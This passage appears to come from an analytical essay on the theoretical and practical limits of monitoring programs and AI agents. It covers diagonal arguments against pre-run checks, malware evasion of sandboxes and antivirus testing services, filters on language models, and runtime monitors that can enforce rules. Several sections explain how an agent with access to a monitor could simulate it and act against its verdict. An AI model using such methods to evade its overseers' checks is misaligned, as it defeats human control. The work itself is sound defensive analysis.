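Even the sandbox is exact only for a single run on a fixed input, which is all that the safety rule in Pérez-Acle's set-up covers. If the program reads a customer's file or the day's date, a sandbox run shows only what the program does with the file or date that the tester supplied. Testing every input of L bits could take 2^L runs, as with the neural network above.

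A developer can pass some of the work to whoever writes the program. In proof-carrying code, each program comes with a proof that it follows the rule, and the monitor only has to check the proof, which may be much quicker than finding one. However, nobody knows whether short, easily checked proofs exist for all the programs that obey a time-limited rule and all those that break it. Pérez-Acle shows that if they did, this would settle an open question in complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. A monitor can also sometimes check a long computation with little computation of its own by using secret random draws, if it accepts a small chance of error.

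The same argument works for memory. Suppose D is exact for all programs that use at most m bits of memory, with no limit on D's running time. Consider a program that runs D on its own text and does the opposite of what the verdict implies. It needs the memory that D uses plus an amount proportional to the length of D's code. If the total is m bits or less, D has to judge this program and gets it wrong. So D must use more than m bits minus an amount proportional to the length of its code. An exact checker therefore needs at least about as much memory as the programs it judges are allowed to use. This supports a weaker form of the reply by Melo and colleagues, since the proof doesn't show that the checker must be much bigger than those programs.

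The finite memory of real machines doesn't make exact checking practical. A program with m bits of memory can run for up to 2^m steps before it repeats a state. Checking exactly what a program does in its first 2^m steps takes a number of steps proportional to 2^m for some program whose length is proportional to m. Even for m = 100, 2^100 steps would take 40,000 years at 10^18 steps per second.

### Random programs and programs written against the check

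Pérez-Acle ran the construction on a computer with eight pre-run checks, which he calls gatekeepers. Three simulated the submitted program, one for all T steps, one for T/2 steps, and one for √T steps. Of the other five, one looked for the forbidden instruction in the program's text, one judged the program by its length, one flipped a coin, one permitted everything, and one forbade everything. For each check, a generator wrote a program designed to defeat it at each of eight time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps.

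The check that simulated all T steps was right about the program written against it at all eight time limits, and took T + 1 steps each time. It was also right in all 40 cases from a set of ordinary programs. The other seven checks were wrong about the programs written against them every time. For example, the check that simulated half the time limit finished after T/2 + 1 steps, and the program written against it opened the safe two steps later, still within the limit.

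These results follow from the proof, so they confirm that the construction works but don't show how often such programs would arise in practice. The coin-flipping check presumably never guessed right because Pérez-Acle fixed the random seed in all his experiments, which allowed a copy of the check to reproduce its coin flips. If the flips had been drawn secretly, the program could not have predicted them.

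To find out how often ordinary programs perform the forbidden action, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% ever performed it. He then tested a simple check that runs a program for a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, and permits it if it hasn't performed the forbidden action by then.

| Horizon | Share of unsafe programs missed, at length 24 |
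|---|---|
| 8 steps | 30.2% |
| 16 steps | 2.9% |
| 32 steps | 0.2% |

At 64 steps, the check missed two programs in the whole collection, and at 128 steps or more it missed none. Most unsafe programs broke the rule early, with the median first violation between steps 2 and 6 at every program length. The number of steps needed to catch 99% of unsafe programs rose with program length, from 3 at length 4 to 21 at length 24.

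A longer horizon did not help with every rule. The secrecy rule requires a program to publish the same report for either of two secrets. Under this rule, the check wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on program length, at every horizon from 64 to 4,096 steps. Each of the 5,433 programs it wrongly rejected at 1,024 steps published the same endless sequence for both secrets, but at different speeds, so the two reports had different lengths when the check stopped to compare them.

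Even a program that doesn't refer to the check can misbehave after the check's horizon. Pérez-Acle also tested his program that misbehaves only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. The check permitted it at every horizon up to a million steps, by which time the program had examined the even numbers up to about two million. The check caught a similar program, which searched for a square number of at least one million, by step 1,001. The check could detect violations within its horizon but gave no information about later steps.

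The same kind of check performs very differently in the two experiments. A run of 128 steps finds every violation in a sample of more than two million when nobody chooses the programs with the check in mind, but even half the permitted running time is too little when somebody does. Pérez-Acle therefore calls the obstruction adversarial rather than typical. The figure of 128 steps shouldn't be carried over to real software, because random instruction sequences are not much like the code that people or AI agents write, and a different mix of programs would give different rates. A coding agent's ordinary mistakes may well resemble a typical sample of some kind, but any deliberate violations would depend on what the agent knew about the check and how much computing power it had to analyse it.

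### Who can simulate whom

Philosophers argued about this last point in the 1960s, while debating whether human behaviour is predictable. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, began with predictions that defeat themselves. If an insurer refuses to cover a driver for collisions, the driver learns that the insurer expects another accident, and may take more care and prove the insurer wrong. Keeping the prediction secret easily avoids this problem, but Scriven claimed that for some people secrecy would not help.

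He imagines a person who is choosing between options and cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option they get. This person knows what information the predictor has and can work out everything it implies about the choice before choosing. If the information implies that they will take a certain option, they can work this out and will take another. So the information implies either a false prediction or no prediction at all. The predictor doesn't have to announce its prediction, because the person can reproduce the calculation.

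Scriven distinguishes this from choosing at random, which the chooser could also do. A random choice among n options gives the predictor a one-in-n chance of being right. Reproducing the prediction and then doing something else removes that chance, so its advantage over choosing at random is greatest when there are few options. Scriven also answers the suggestion that an onlooker could predict the chooser by assuming they will act contrary to the prediction. With more than two options, the onlooker learns only which one the chooser will not take. If the chooser also wants to prove the onlooker wrong, and knows what the onlooker knows, the same argument applies to the onlooker.

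Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, point out that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes that the predictor and the chooser can both have enough time and computing power to finish their calculations. They call this the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to accept it. The predictor must finish its prediction for its failure to mean anything, and the chooser must finish reproducing that prediction to be sure of falsifying it. But the time and computing power each needs depend on how much calculating the other does.

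Scriven's argument assumes that a predictor and a chooser can both have enough computing power to finish their calculations against each other. Lewis and Richardson explain why this premise is easy to miss. For any given chooser, there could be a predictor with enough computing power to finish, and for any given predictor, there could be a chooser with enough. It doesn't follow that both can have enough against each other. If only the predictor finishes, its prediction is right. If the predictor doesn't finish, it can only guess, so there is no prediction to falsify. Lewis and Richardson treat Scriven's conclusion as a proof that his premise is false.

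One could try to rescue the argument by giving the chooser unlimited computing power, so that they can always wait until they have reproduced the prediction. Lewis and Richardson answer that the predictor could then have unlimited power too. If either finished, the other could eventually finish as well, which brings back the premise. So neither would ever finish, and Lewis and Richardson do not accept that an endless calculation is possible even in principle.

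The budget theorem quantifies the same conflict. The program d_T is the chooser, with T steps available, and the check D is the predictor. If D takes much less than T steps, d_T can finish running its copy of D and act, and D is wrong. If D takes long enough, d_T runs out of time and D can be right. No division of computing power makes D always right and also lets d_T finish in time.

An agent with full access can therefore defeat a monitor by this method only if it can also run the monitor, or something close to it, in the time it has. A developer can make this harder by limiting the agent's computing power or giving the monitor more, although a monitor that has to watch thousands of agents may have little computing power for each action. A rough imitation of the monitor might be enough for an agent that can tolerate being caught occasionally, and a monitor can be useful without being exact.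 The theorem doesn't establish which side would win in these imperfect cases.

In 1984, Cohen described a defence that depends on this kind of time limit, although in his case the virus has to do the recognising. His example was a compiler described by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, that recognises when it is compiling the system's login program and adds a hidden way for its author to log in. Cohen suggested rewriting the login program so thoroughly that the compiler would no longer recognise it. The defence works if the "best AI program of the day" could not establish within a given time that the two versions are equivalent, and the compiler finishes its work in less than that time. It doesn't depend on the theorem that no algorithm can always determine whether two programs are equivalent.

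A defence of this kind can work now and fail later, when programs are faster or better at analysing code. Cohen's test was much easier to pass in 1984 than it is now. He also remarked that the compiler's method of recognition would probably be simple to work around if it were known exactly. In his example this favours the defender, who can study the compiler, but it favours the agent when the agent has full access to the monitor.

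### Results that depend on unproved assumptions

Other results about limited monitors rely on conjectures to show that a task is hard. The best-known conjecture is that P and NP are different. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the length of the input. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity blog, 2026). Checking a proposed group is easy, but no known method of finding one is significantly faster than trying all the groups.

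Another such problem is satisfiability (SAT), deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. SAT is *NP-complete*, which means that it is in NP and that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP.

In the early 2000s, the computer scientist Spinellis used SAT to study a more realistic detection task than Cohen's. The detector has to recognise only the variants of one known virus of limited length, rather than every possible virus. If the virus never changes, this is easy, because a standard text-search algorithm can find a pattern of M characters in a program of N characters in at most N + M steps. Spinellis proved that for some viruses that change as they spread, reliable detection is NP-complete.

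The virus in his proof carries a formula, a counter, and a record of whether any choice of values has yet made the formula true. Each new copy tries the next choice, updates the record, and raises the counter by one. For example, the formula "(x₀ or x₁) and not x₀" has two variables and so four choices of values. The third choice, x₀ false and x₁ true, makes it true, so after four generations the virus carries the record "true" and the counter 4. In general, a program with the record "true" and the final counter value is a descendant of the original virus exactly when the formula can be made true. A detector that could reliably determine in polynomial time whether such a program is a descendant of the virus would therefore solve SAT in polynomial time.

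Spinellis also shows that the difficulty comes from requiring an exact detector, and that a detector can be fast if it catches every variant but is allowed some false alarms. Such a detector could flag every program with this structure, whatever its record and counter, in time proportional to the program's length. Its false alarms would be programs that look just like the virus but could never have descended from it, and few users would miss them.

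Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study filters on language models in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They assume that the filter can submit prompts to the model during training but cannot inspect the model's weights, and that the filter has less computing power than the model. They make the second assumption because a filter as powerful as the model could replace it, and someone would then have to make sure the filter was safe. Their main theorem is that for some models, no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

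The theorem assumes that *time-lock puzzles* exist, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, however clever the solver is. Further theorems cover any filter that runs in polynomial time, even one more powerful than the model, but only where the model cooperates with the malicious user. They rely on weaker assumptions, either that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse (one-way functions) or that public-key encryption is secure. Ball and colleagues prove a similar limit for output filters in settings where it is hard to tell whether an output is harmful.

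Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters cannot make a model safe. This goes further than their theorems, which prove that some models defeat such filters but not that any model in use does. They grant that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways, but reply that contrived weaknesses have turned into real ones before. They cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum in which thieves stole more than $60 million through a flaw that had once looked artificial.

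The main theorem depends as much on its assumption about computing power as on the cryptography. It does not apply to a code reviewer that uses the same model as the coding agent and spends a similar amount of computation on each change. It is more relevant to a small, fast classifier that screens everything a large model reads. Developers often want such classifiers because they need little computation, but developers who use them give up any general guarantee.

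### What changed in October 2026

The conjecture that P differs from NP implies only that SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm. In 1999, Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, about 3-SAT. This is the version of SAT in which the formula consists of clauses with three variables each. Under the hypothesis, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for formulas with n variables. Researchers have used this assumption to prove that many other problems must also take exponential time.

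In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false, and published a version that a computer had checked. As Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the algorithm solves SAT for clauses of any fixed size in a time whose main factor is

2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so the total eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every constant c. This also refutes the stronger version of the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered.

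Claims that a monitor's task must take exponential time now need a different justification if they relied on this hypothesis. There is no practical effect for now. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method people already use to solve SAT problems in practice.

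The budget theorem is unaffected, since it doesn't depend on any conjecture about SAT. Spinellis's theorem also stands, because it establishes that reliable detection is as hard as SAT without specifying how hard SAT is. But it no longer follows that a detector for his virus must take exponential time. The new algorithms don't refute the assumptions that Ball and colleagues make, because one-way functions and public-key encryption only have to withstand attacks that run in polynomial time, and the new algorithms take far longer than that.

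P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. If P equals NP, an exact polynomial-time detector exists for Spinellis's virus, and one-way functions and secure public-key encryption do not exist. A proof that P differs from NP would confirm that no such detector exists, but it would not show that one-way functions or secure public-key encryption exist, because encryption needs problems that are hard in nearly every case that comes up, and P versus NP is about only the hardest cases.

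## What malware detection shows about detectors that attackers can test

The theorems show that every detector misclassifies some programs, but they don't show how many of the programs people actually write it misclassifies. Antivirus companies have decades of experience with this question. They also face adaptive adversaries, because people who write malware (malicious software) can get the antivirus products their victims use and test the malware on them first.

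A *signature* is a pattern, such as a sequence of bytes, that identifies a known malicious file. *Behavioural detection* means judging a program by what it does while it runs. In malware analysis, a *sandbox* is a closed-off computer, usually a simulated one, on which analysts run a suspicious program and record its actions. A signature scan is a pre-run check, and behavioural detection on a user's machine is a runtime monitor. A sandbox falls between the two, because its verdict is based on real actions but is still a prediction about what the program will do on a different computer.

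At first, antivirus scanners looked for signatures, so malware authors began to disguise their files. Analysts responded by running suspicious files in sandboxes, and authors then wrote malware that checks for signs of analysis and hides its malicious behaviour if it finds them. Researchers later made sandboxes harder to recognise, and vendors added behavioural detection on users' own machines. The older methods remain in use.

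### How much malware hides from analysis

In *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*, Maffia, Nisi and colleagues (2021) measured how often malware checks for signs that it is being analysed. They built a tool that recognises 53 publicly documented ways of doing so. Where it can, the tool also gives the program misleading answers so that the program carries on as if it were not being analysed. They ran 183,340 Windows programs for five minutes each: 20,000 malicious programs from each year from 2016 to 2020, 69,700 from a single month, 3,769 from targeted campaigns by organised groups, and 9,871 legitimate programs for comparison.

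| Programs | Share that used at least one evasive technique |
|---|---|
| Malware from 2016 | 32.0% |
| Malware from 2017 | 32.0% |
| Malware from 2018 | 29.8% |
| Malware from 2019 | 35.8% |
| Malware from 2020 | 40.4% |
| Malware from targeted campaigns | 29.6% |
| Legitimate programs | 8.4% |

These figures are shares of the programs that started. About half of the legitimate programs failed to start, mostly because they were missing components that an installer would normally supply.

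The researchers left out the four most common techniques on their original list because these turned out to have ordinary uses. For example, a program may estimate how long a task will take by checking the time since the computer started. When the researchers varied the answers to these checks, 92% of the programs using the four techniques behaved the same, so they were probably not trying to evade anything. A detector that treated every such check as suspicious would raise many false alarms.

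In every dataset, the typical evasive program used just one evasion technique. But the tool could recognise only documented techniques, so the figures are best read as lower bounds. This limitation matters most for the targeted campaigns, where the attackers may have had the skill to invent their own techniques.

Galloro, Polino and colleagues (2022) studied a longer period in *A Systematical and longitudinal study of evasive behaviors in windows malware*, cataloguing 92 evasion techniques and analysing 45,375 malicious programs from 2010 to 2019. The prevalence of evasive malware rose by 12% over the decade, which they call a slight increase, but the techniques changed considerably. Malware authors seem to have mainly replaced old techniques rather than taken up evasion in greater numbers.

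Evasion can also lose the attacker victims. Maffia and colleagues found that checks for virtual machines, which are simulated computers, had become less common in malware. They suggest this is because companies now run many of their servers on virtual machines, so malware that avoided them would miss many valuable targets.

### How much a sandbox sees

A sandbox can also miss things even when the program isn't hiding. In *Does Every Second Count?* (2021), Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues ran about 100,000 programs, most of them malicious, for up to 15 minutes each and recorded which parts of their code ran. A single run typically executed 10% to 40% of a program's code. About 98% of the code that ran did so in the first two minutes.

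Running the program for longer therefore adds little. A classifier they trained to recognise malware was about as accurate with one minute of data as with ten. Similarly, Pérez-Acle found that most of the random programs that ever broke the rule did so within a few steps. Security companies already use short runs. Küchler and colleagues submitted a harmless test program that reported back to them at regular intervals, and 32 sandboxes ran it within a month, generally for 30 seconds to four minutes.

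However, the short run leaves most of the program's code untested. A program contains code for many situations, and only a few of them arise in one run. For example, one family of banking malware looked for particular programs to attack, didn't find them in the sandbox, and stopped, so a longer run would not have helped. This is the practical form of the previous section's problem of testing a program on every possible input. Evasion is probably not the main reason so much code goes untested, because legitimate programs also ran only 24% of their code on average, much the same as malware.

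Küchler and colleagues estimate that 2 to 3% of malware evades a sandbox that takes no countermeasures by waiting until the analysis ends. They acknowledge that some programs may have recognised their sandbox and kept running without doing anything malicious, which their measurements would not reveal. Two minutes is also too short for some purposes. An earlier study they cite ran malware for an hour and saw only 23.6% of the network destinations in the first five minutes.

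### From the sandbox to users' machines

Researchers often train and test detectors on separate sets of sandbox recordings, which are easy to collect in bulk. In *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, Kaya, Chen and colleagues asked how well such detectors work on real users' machines. They had about a million recordings of programs that an antivirus company's customers ran in more than 100 countries between January and July 2018. The recordings came from about 25,000 harmless programs and 900 malicious ones. The company's earlier checks had not identified any of these programs as harmless or malicious, so the malicious ones had caused real infections.

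Kaya and colleagues tested three published designs for machine-learning detectors, setting each to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless programs. The table gives approximate results for the best design.

| Where the training recordings came from | Where the test recordings came from | Malware detected |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes | Sandboxes | 95% |
| Sandboxes | Users' machines | 17% |
| Users' machines | Users' machines | 49% |

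Part of the gap comes from which programs the detector has to judge. Antivirus products use a series of methods, starting with lists of known files and signatures. Behavioural detection gets only the programs that the earlier methods could not classify, which are harder than average. Malware from no known family made up 23.8% of the malicious programs from users' machines but only 4.8% of those in the sandbox collection. When Kaya and colleagues changed the mix of sandbox samples to match the harder mix from users' machines, the detection rate fell from about 95% to about 60%, even though the detector still used sandbox recordings.

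Some researchers make their tests easier by discarding programs on which antivirus products disagree. When Kaya and colleagues did the same, the detection rate for detectors trained and tested on users' machines rose from 49.5% to 66.9%. The discarded programs made up over a quarter of the original test, and a deployed detector has to judge such programs too.

The other main reason for the gap is that programs behave differently on different computers. Related malicious programs produce very similar recordings in a sandbox, so a detector can learn features of the sandbox instead of features of malware. Malware that recognises a sandbox also often stops early, and the detectors learned to treat the resulting very short recordings as a sign of malware. This made the detectors look better in testing than they were in use, because malware has no reason to stop early on a victim's machine.

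Kaya and colleagues tried several ways to close the gap, including training the detectors to classify different recordings of the same program the same way. These methods raised detection on users' machines only from 17% to 22% for detectors trained in sandboxes, and from 49% to 52% for those trained on users' machines.

The 17% figure applies only to the last method in the chain, after the others have removed most of the easy cases, so it does not mean that antivirus products miss 83% of malware. The data also come from one company in 2018 and include only 900 malicious programs. On the other hand, the researchers chose their best models using the same data they reported results on, so the figures are more likely to be too high than too low. The study's main lesson is that a detector's score on a convenient collection of samples can be several times its score on the cases that reach it in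 use, even if no attacker has studied that particular detector.

### Attackers who test first

Court records show that many attackers study the detectors. From at least 2009 until 2016, a Latvian resident named Ruslans Bondars ran Scan4You, an online service that scanned a file with many antivirus products and reported which ones detected it. Judge Diaz's opinion in *United States v. Ruslans Bondars* (2020) identifies anonymity as the service's key feature. Legitimate scanning services pass what they receive to antivirus companies, but Scan4You promised its users that it would not. A malware author could therefore learn which products detected the malware without giving the antivirus companies a copy.

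Scan4You had at least thousands of users, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*. One of them tested malware later used to steal about 40 million payment card numbers from shops across the United States, in an intrusion that cost one retailer about $292 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Hacker linked to Target data breach gets 14 years in prison* (2018) connects the service to malware used in the 2013 breach of the retailer Target. Another user built Scan4You into Citadel, a malware toolkit that infected over 11 million computers and led to more than $500 million in fraud losses.

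Bondars argued that the service had legitimate uses and that he was not responsible for what customers did with it. A jury convicted him in 2018 of conspiracy and aiding computer intrusions, and the appeals court upheld the convictions. The evidence included messages in which he and his partner discussed using the service to develop their own malware.

Scan4You let its customers query the detectors, and this was enough to achieve much the same result as Cohen's contradictory virus. A customer revised the malware by hand until the detectors no longer recognised it, then released it. This method doesn't require knowing how the detectors work or rely on an undecidable problem. It does require the detectors to stay the same between the test and the attack, and antivirus companies update their products continually.

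Testing can also expose the attacker. Trend Micro's *Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Operators Convicted* describes how the company, which makes antivirus software, watched Scan4You for years. Scan4You had switched off the reports that would have told Trend Micro about scanned files. But it also let users check whether security companies considered a web address malicious, and those queries went to Trend Micro's servers. Malware authors usually made these checks just before starting a campaign, so the company could often block the addresses before anyone used them. Trend Micro has an interest in this account, although according to a footnote in the court's opinion, an FBI agent conceded that he may have relied on the company's information.

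Scan4You went offline in May 2017 after the arrests. Trend Micro expected its users to move to the only other major such service, but saw no significant growth there and concluded that most of them had stopped using public testing services. Some may have started testing privately, which Trend Micro would not have seen.

The trade has continued anyway. In May 2025, American, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized four websites, which The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* lists as AVCheck.net, Crypt.guru, Cryptor.live and Cryptor.biz. Between them, the sites offered both software for disguising malware and tests against antivirus products. *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas, adds that investigators made undercover purchases and linked the services to known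 ransomware groups.

### Detection rates in 2025 and 2026

Antivirus products nevertheless do very well in independent tests. AV-Comparatives, an Austrian testing organisation, tried 20 consumer products on 10,000 malicious files in March 2026 (*Malware Protection Test*, 2026). It scanned the files with each product, both online and offline, then ran those that the product had not detected. It counted a miss if the product failed to prevent or reverse all of the malware's changes.

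| | Lowest product | Average | Highest product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected by a scan, offline | 56.1% | 91.2% | 98.6% |
| Detected by a scan, online | 88.2% | 96.8% | 99.1% |
| Stopped before, during or after running | 99.09% | 99.79% | 99.98% |

On average, an online scan missed about 320 of the 10,000 files, but only about 21 compromised the computer, so the products stopped more than nine in ten of the files the scan had missed. Watching what programs do made a large difference, as did the connection to the vendors' servers, where many products keep some of their detection rules. AV-Comparatives notes that keeping rules on servers also makes it harder for malware authors to adapt quickly to new ones. Attackers can still learn something about hidden rules by querying a detector.

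The products raised between 2 and 54 false alarms on a collection of harmless files, with an average of 14. The trade-off between misses and false alarms does not explain the differences between products. Panda raised the most false alarms and also had the second-lowest protection rate, while Kaspersky raised the fewest and stopped 99.97% of the malware.

Kaya and colleagues found that detectors at the same late stage caught less than half of the malware, and the choice of files probably accounts for much of the difference. AV-Comparatives chose recent malware that was already widespread. It stopped collecting files at the beginning of February and tested the products a month later with their latest updates, so vendors had several weeks to respond. The malware in Kaya and colleagues' study was unknown to the vendor when it ran. Commercial products also combine more kinds of information than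 the research detectors did. AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026), which used 212 cases, cautions that a product that blocks all the widespread malware in the test will not necessarily stop every threat.

A research dataset shows more clearly how detectors perform on malware that has just appeared. For *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected information about more than 3.2 million files that people submitted between September 2023 and December 2024 to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. They trained a standard machine-learning detector on the first 52 weeks and tested it on the last 12. It caught 94.48% of the malware with false alarms on 1% of the harmless files, but they point out that many detection tasks need a false-alarm rate below 0.1%.

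The dataset also includes a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that none of the antivirus products detected at first. Joyce and colleagues compared the detector's performance on different groups of files using a score that is 1 if the detector ranks every malicious file as more suspicious than every harmless one, and lower if it ranks any harmless file above a malicious one.

| Malicious files in the test | Score |
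|---|---|
| All malware from the last 12 weeks | 0.997 |
| 2,709 files from families that were absent from the training data | 0.899 |
| 6,315 files that every antivirus product missed at first | 0.572 |

This score also tends to fall when malicious files are rarer, and they were much rarer in the second and third tests than in the first. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the detector scored much higher on the new families than on the challenge files, even though the new families were rarer. Joyce and colleagues had not tuned their detector, so a better one would probably score somewhat higher. But their detector played no part in selecting the challenge files, which had got past about 70 other products. Its poor results on those files suggest that different detectors share some weaknesses. An attacker who tests against several products may therefore become better at evading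 others too.

Detection of the same files also improved over time. Joyce and colleagues counted a file as malicious only if at least five unrelated products detected it, so every file in the challenge set went from no detections to at least five, in scans at least 30 days apart. If no product detected a file in the later scan either, the dataset lists it as harmless. Malware that stayed hidden for longer would therefore not appear among the misses, so the data doesn't show that products eventually catch everything.

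### Do detectors always lose?

This record can be read as showing that detectors always lose to attackers who can test against them. Scan4You's customers could keep revising their malware until the products they cared about missed it, and nothing in the record suggests that a determined author would usually fail. The files in the challenge set got past every product on the day they appeared. Vendors can repair their detectors, but attackers can then test against the repaired versions, much as someone can build a new contradictory virus around each new detector.

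However, the evidence for this reading comes mostly from successful attacks. Prosecutors described the Scan4You customers who did the most damage and left out those who gave up. Joyce and colleagues chose the challenge files because every product had missed them, and they describe such cases as rare. Neither source shows how often attackers who test first get through, or for how long. "Always" is also too strong, because malware that passes a scan still has to run without setting off behavioural detection and keep working after the vendors' next update.

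On the other reading, detectors remain useful because they make attackers spend more effort and money, use information from one victim to protect the rest, and stop the many attackers who do not adapt. Thousands of people used a criminal service to get around detection, which is good evidence that it is an obstacle. But such services also reduce the effort and money attackers need. Trend Micro argues that they help beginners become established cybercriminals, because an inexperienced author can use a tool that somebody else built.

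Once a vendor identifies a malicious file, it can quickly protect all its customers from that file, and services such as VirusTotal share the file with other vendors. This probably explains much of the difference between the 99.79% average for widespread malware and the much poorer results for malware that nobody had identified yet.

The number of attackers who don't adapt is harder to establish. In the study by Maffia and colleagues, about 60% of the malware from 2020 used none of the evasive techniques that their tool could count. But those techniques are for avoiding analysis while a program runs, and an attacker who uses none of them may still have disguised the file or tested it on a scanning service. The high detection rates show that most malware in circulation doesn't stay ahead of the products, but not whether the attackers never tried to or tried and were overtaken.

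The two readings fit different kinds of attack. Someone who sends the same malware to millions of people needs it to keep working for days or weeks, and every new victim gives vendors another chance to obtain a copy. Detection can make such a campaign much less profitable even if it misses the malware at first. An attacker with a single target needs to get past detection only once. Vendors may add the malware to their lists a month later, but that doesn't help a company whose customers' card numbers have already been stolen.

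The detectors made these errors because they had not encountered similar malware, their training recordings were unrepresentative, or the program ran too briefly to use most of its code. Undecidability played little part. Better data and more computing power can reduce such errors, and the products' high scores suggest that they have. But the theorems show that no detector can catch all malware without blocking some harmless programs, and an attacker who can test in private needs only one of the remaining errors.

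## Stopping actions instead of predicting them

In AV-Comparatives' March 2026 test, antivirus products stopped most of the malware that their scans had missed, largely by watching what the programs did. A pre-run check has to predict what a program will do, and no such check is right about every program. A runtime monitor only has to recognise and stop a forbidden action when the program is about to perform it. For some rules, such a monitor can be exact even if the agent has full access to it.

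### A monitor that the agent can read

Suppose a company lets an AI agent prepare payments, under the rule that no payment leaves without the finance director's signature. The signature is digital. The director's computer holds a private key, which is a secret number, and uses it to calculate a signature from the details of one payment. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody knows a feasible way to produce one without the private key. The monitor sits between the agent and the bank, and handles each request like this:

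1. Read the payee, the amount and the payment number.
2. Use the public key to check that the signature fits these details.
3. Check that no earlier payment had the same number.
4. Send the payment if both checks succeed, and refuse it otherwise.

Now suppose the agent has the monitor's code, the public key and the list of used payment numbers. It can then run a copy of the monitor to find out how the real one will respond to any request. Cohen's contradictory virus used this kind of knowledge to prove its detector wrong by doing the opposite of what the verdict implied, and the agent could try the same.

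| Verdict from the agent's copy | How the agent could go against it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "refuse" | Request the payment anyway | The real monitor refuses, and no money leaves |
| "send" | Don't request the payment | No money leaves, and the rule still holds |

The payment monitor makes no error in either case because it doesn't predict what the agent will do. "Send" means that the payment is permitted, not that the agent will make it, and the monitor carries out "refuse" itself. Cohen's detector, by contrast, made a prediction that the program could falsify. Pérez-Acle explains that a runtime monitor changes how a program runs instead of classifying the program as written, which is why it can give a guarantee that his theorems rule out for checks made before the program runs.

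With full access, the agent can tell which requests will fail and avoid making them, but it can't get an unsigned payment through. Having more computing power than the monitor doesn't help either, unless the agent has enough to forge a signature. Nobody has proved that forgery is infeasible, and if P equals NP, an efficient method of forging signatures exists. A company that didn't want to depend on forgery being infeasible could have the director record approvals in a database that the agent can't write to, and have the monitor look them up there.

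### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor of this kind could possibly enforce. His monitors see each step of a program and can halt it, but they have no information about what the program will do later or what it might have done instead. He proved that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

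1. The rule judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair the violation.
3. Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet these conditions are *safety properties*, which require that some bad thing never happens. One of Schneider's examples is that a program may not send messages after reading a file. A monitor can enforce this rule with only two states, one for before the program reads a file and one for after.

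| What the program has done so far | Next action | Monitor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Read no file | Read a file | Allow it and switch to the other state |
| Read no file | Anything else | Allow it |
| Read a file | Send a message | Halt the program |
| Read a file | Anything else | Allow it |

This monitor stores a single bit, however large or capable the program is, while an exact pre-run check for a prohibition needs at least about as much memory as the programs it evaluates. Some safety properties require a record that keeps growing, but Schneider found that the security rules of real systems seem to need only modest storage. Several monitors running side by side together enforce all their rules, so developers can write and test each rule separately.

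Other rules fail Schneider's conditions. Whether a report reveals a secret depends on what the report would have contained if the secret had been different, so a monitor can't check secrecy from one run alone. A rule that every request must eventually get an answer fails the third condition, because a program that hasn't answered yet may still answer. A monitor can stop a seller from doing anything except deliver after taking a payment, but it can't guarantee delivery, because the seller's program may stop. Of the three rules that Pérez-Acle studied, a halting monitor can therefore enforce only the prohibition.

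*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares monitors with checks made before a program runs, and shows that these checks can enforce all decidable rules and no others. A monitor can enforce nearly all of the same rules by running the check when the program loads, and it can also enforce some undecidable ones. One example is a rule that a program must never write to the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts. Determining in advance whether an arbitrary program will ever do so would solve the halting problem, but a monitor only has to detect when the program is about to write there and stop it.

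A monitor that checks a program as it runs usually slows it down, and may detect a violation late in a long run, when someone has to undo half-finished work. A pre-run check finds the problem before the work begins.

Schneider had already pointed out that some safety properties are unenforceable. Hamlen and colleagues also corrected the earlier theory by showing that requiring a computable test doesn't exclude all of them. Part of the reason is that the monitor's own response can break the rule. For example, a monitor that can only halt programs can't enforce a rule that programs must never halt.

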